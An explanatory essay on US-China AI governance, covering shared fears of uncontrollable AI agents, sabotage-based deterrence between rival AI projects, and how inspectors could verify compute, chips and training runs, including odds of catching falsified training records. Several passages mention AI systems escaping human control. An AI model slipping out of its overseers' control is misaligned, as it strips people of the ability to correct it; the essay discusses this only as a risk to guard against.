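Officials in both countries accept that they share some AI dangers. A country has little protection from an AI system that nobody can control, even if it built the system. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination against safety risks. In Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Researchers went further in July 2025, when scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, met in Shanghai and called for red lines that governments could verify.

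Bessent has also expressed the opposite view, saying in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good", though "we have to watch it". He said he opposed any global rules that might stifle it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does.

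Amodei argues, with some merit, that a country well ahead of its rival can take a few months to work on safety. But the lead has to be large enough, and the rival has to accept it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Each new American restriction gives China another reason to hurry, which makes it harder for the United States to slow down for safety.

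A lead might also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seemed about to give the rival lasting dominance, and that this threat could deter both sides from seeking such dominance. This deterrence works only if each government knows roughly how far the other has got, and a mistaken estimate could lead one to attack a project that would not have given the other dominance. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

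The two views conflict less over warning a rival about runaway agents than over slowing domestic developers. A government that gives a warning loses little of its lead and may avoid retaliation, whereas slowing its developers may give up a good deal of that lead and makes it safer only if the rival does the same. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

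The relationship also depends heavily on the two men in charge of it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University took Trump's friendliness after Republican losses in the midterm elections as a sign that American policy was steady. But Trump was still president after those elections, so they provide little evidence of what a successor would do.

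### What inspectors could check

Rivals who don't trust each other can sometimes rely on inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they counted each other's missiles. Large AI projects need enormous buildings full of chips, which helps inspectors. Analysts can already find most of these sites from satellite photographs, building permits and power connections. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts, enough to require visible equipment outside.

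Satellites reveal much less about what the chips are doing. A company that pauses a training run can use the same machines to answer customers' questions, and the site will still draw roughly as much power. An outside observer might therefore detect a new data centre but not a pause in training that two governments had agreed on. Inspectors with access could count chips and compare serial numbers with sales records, but those records are incomplete because smugglers have got advanced chips into China.

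To check a training run itself, inspectors would need evidence from inside it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained model and keeps a record of the data and code used in between. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training for each one and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

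1 − (1 − f)^k

If the developer falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 checks would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors would not have to repeat the whole training run, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But they would have to do the checks on computers that both sides trusted, because the record contains the developer's most valuable secrets. The method also covers only runs that the developer declares, so inspectors would still need to account for chips that might be training something else.

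| What a government might want to know | What it could use now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rival is building a very large data centre | Satellite photographs and power data | Reliable ways to find small or hidden sites |
| How many advanced chips a site holds | Sales records, and a count if inspectors are let in | A complete register of chips, including Chinese ones |
| Whether a training run has stopped | Statements by the developer or an embedded evaluator | Monitoring that can tell training from other work |
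| Whether a run followed agreed rules | Little, without the developer's cooperation | Secure ways to check records without revealing secrets |

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six largely independent ways in which states could eventually check large AI projects. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If several were in use at once, a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat without risking detection. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technical tools, and the researchers say the remaining problems need "significant progress".

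New chip features would probably take longest, because companies have to design and manufacture the new chips, and older ones stay in use for years. Attached devices could work with existing chips, so they might come sooner. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they would protect people less reliably where the government controls the courts and the press.

Either government may also see a monitoring device as a weapon. In July 2025, after American politicians proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A cautious official in Beijing would have to assume that a chip that lets the United States confirm a halt in China's training might also let it force one. If China switches to its own chips, American officials will have the same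 worry about any monitoring that Chinese engineers build.

The two countries could reduce this problem by designing the devices together and letting each side take samples apart. Technical staff from both would have to work together for years, and that work could begin well before either government was ready to agree on a limit.
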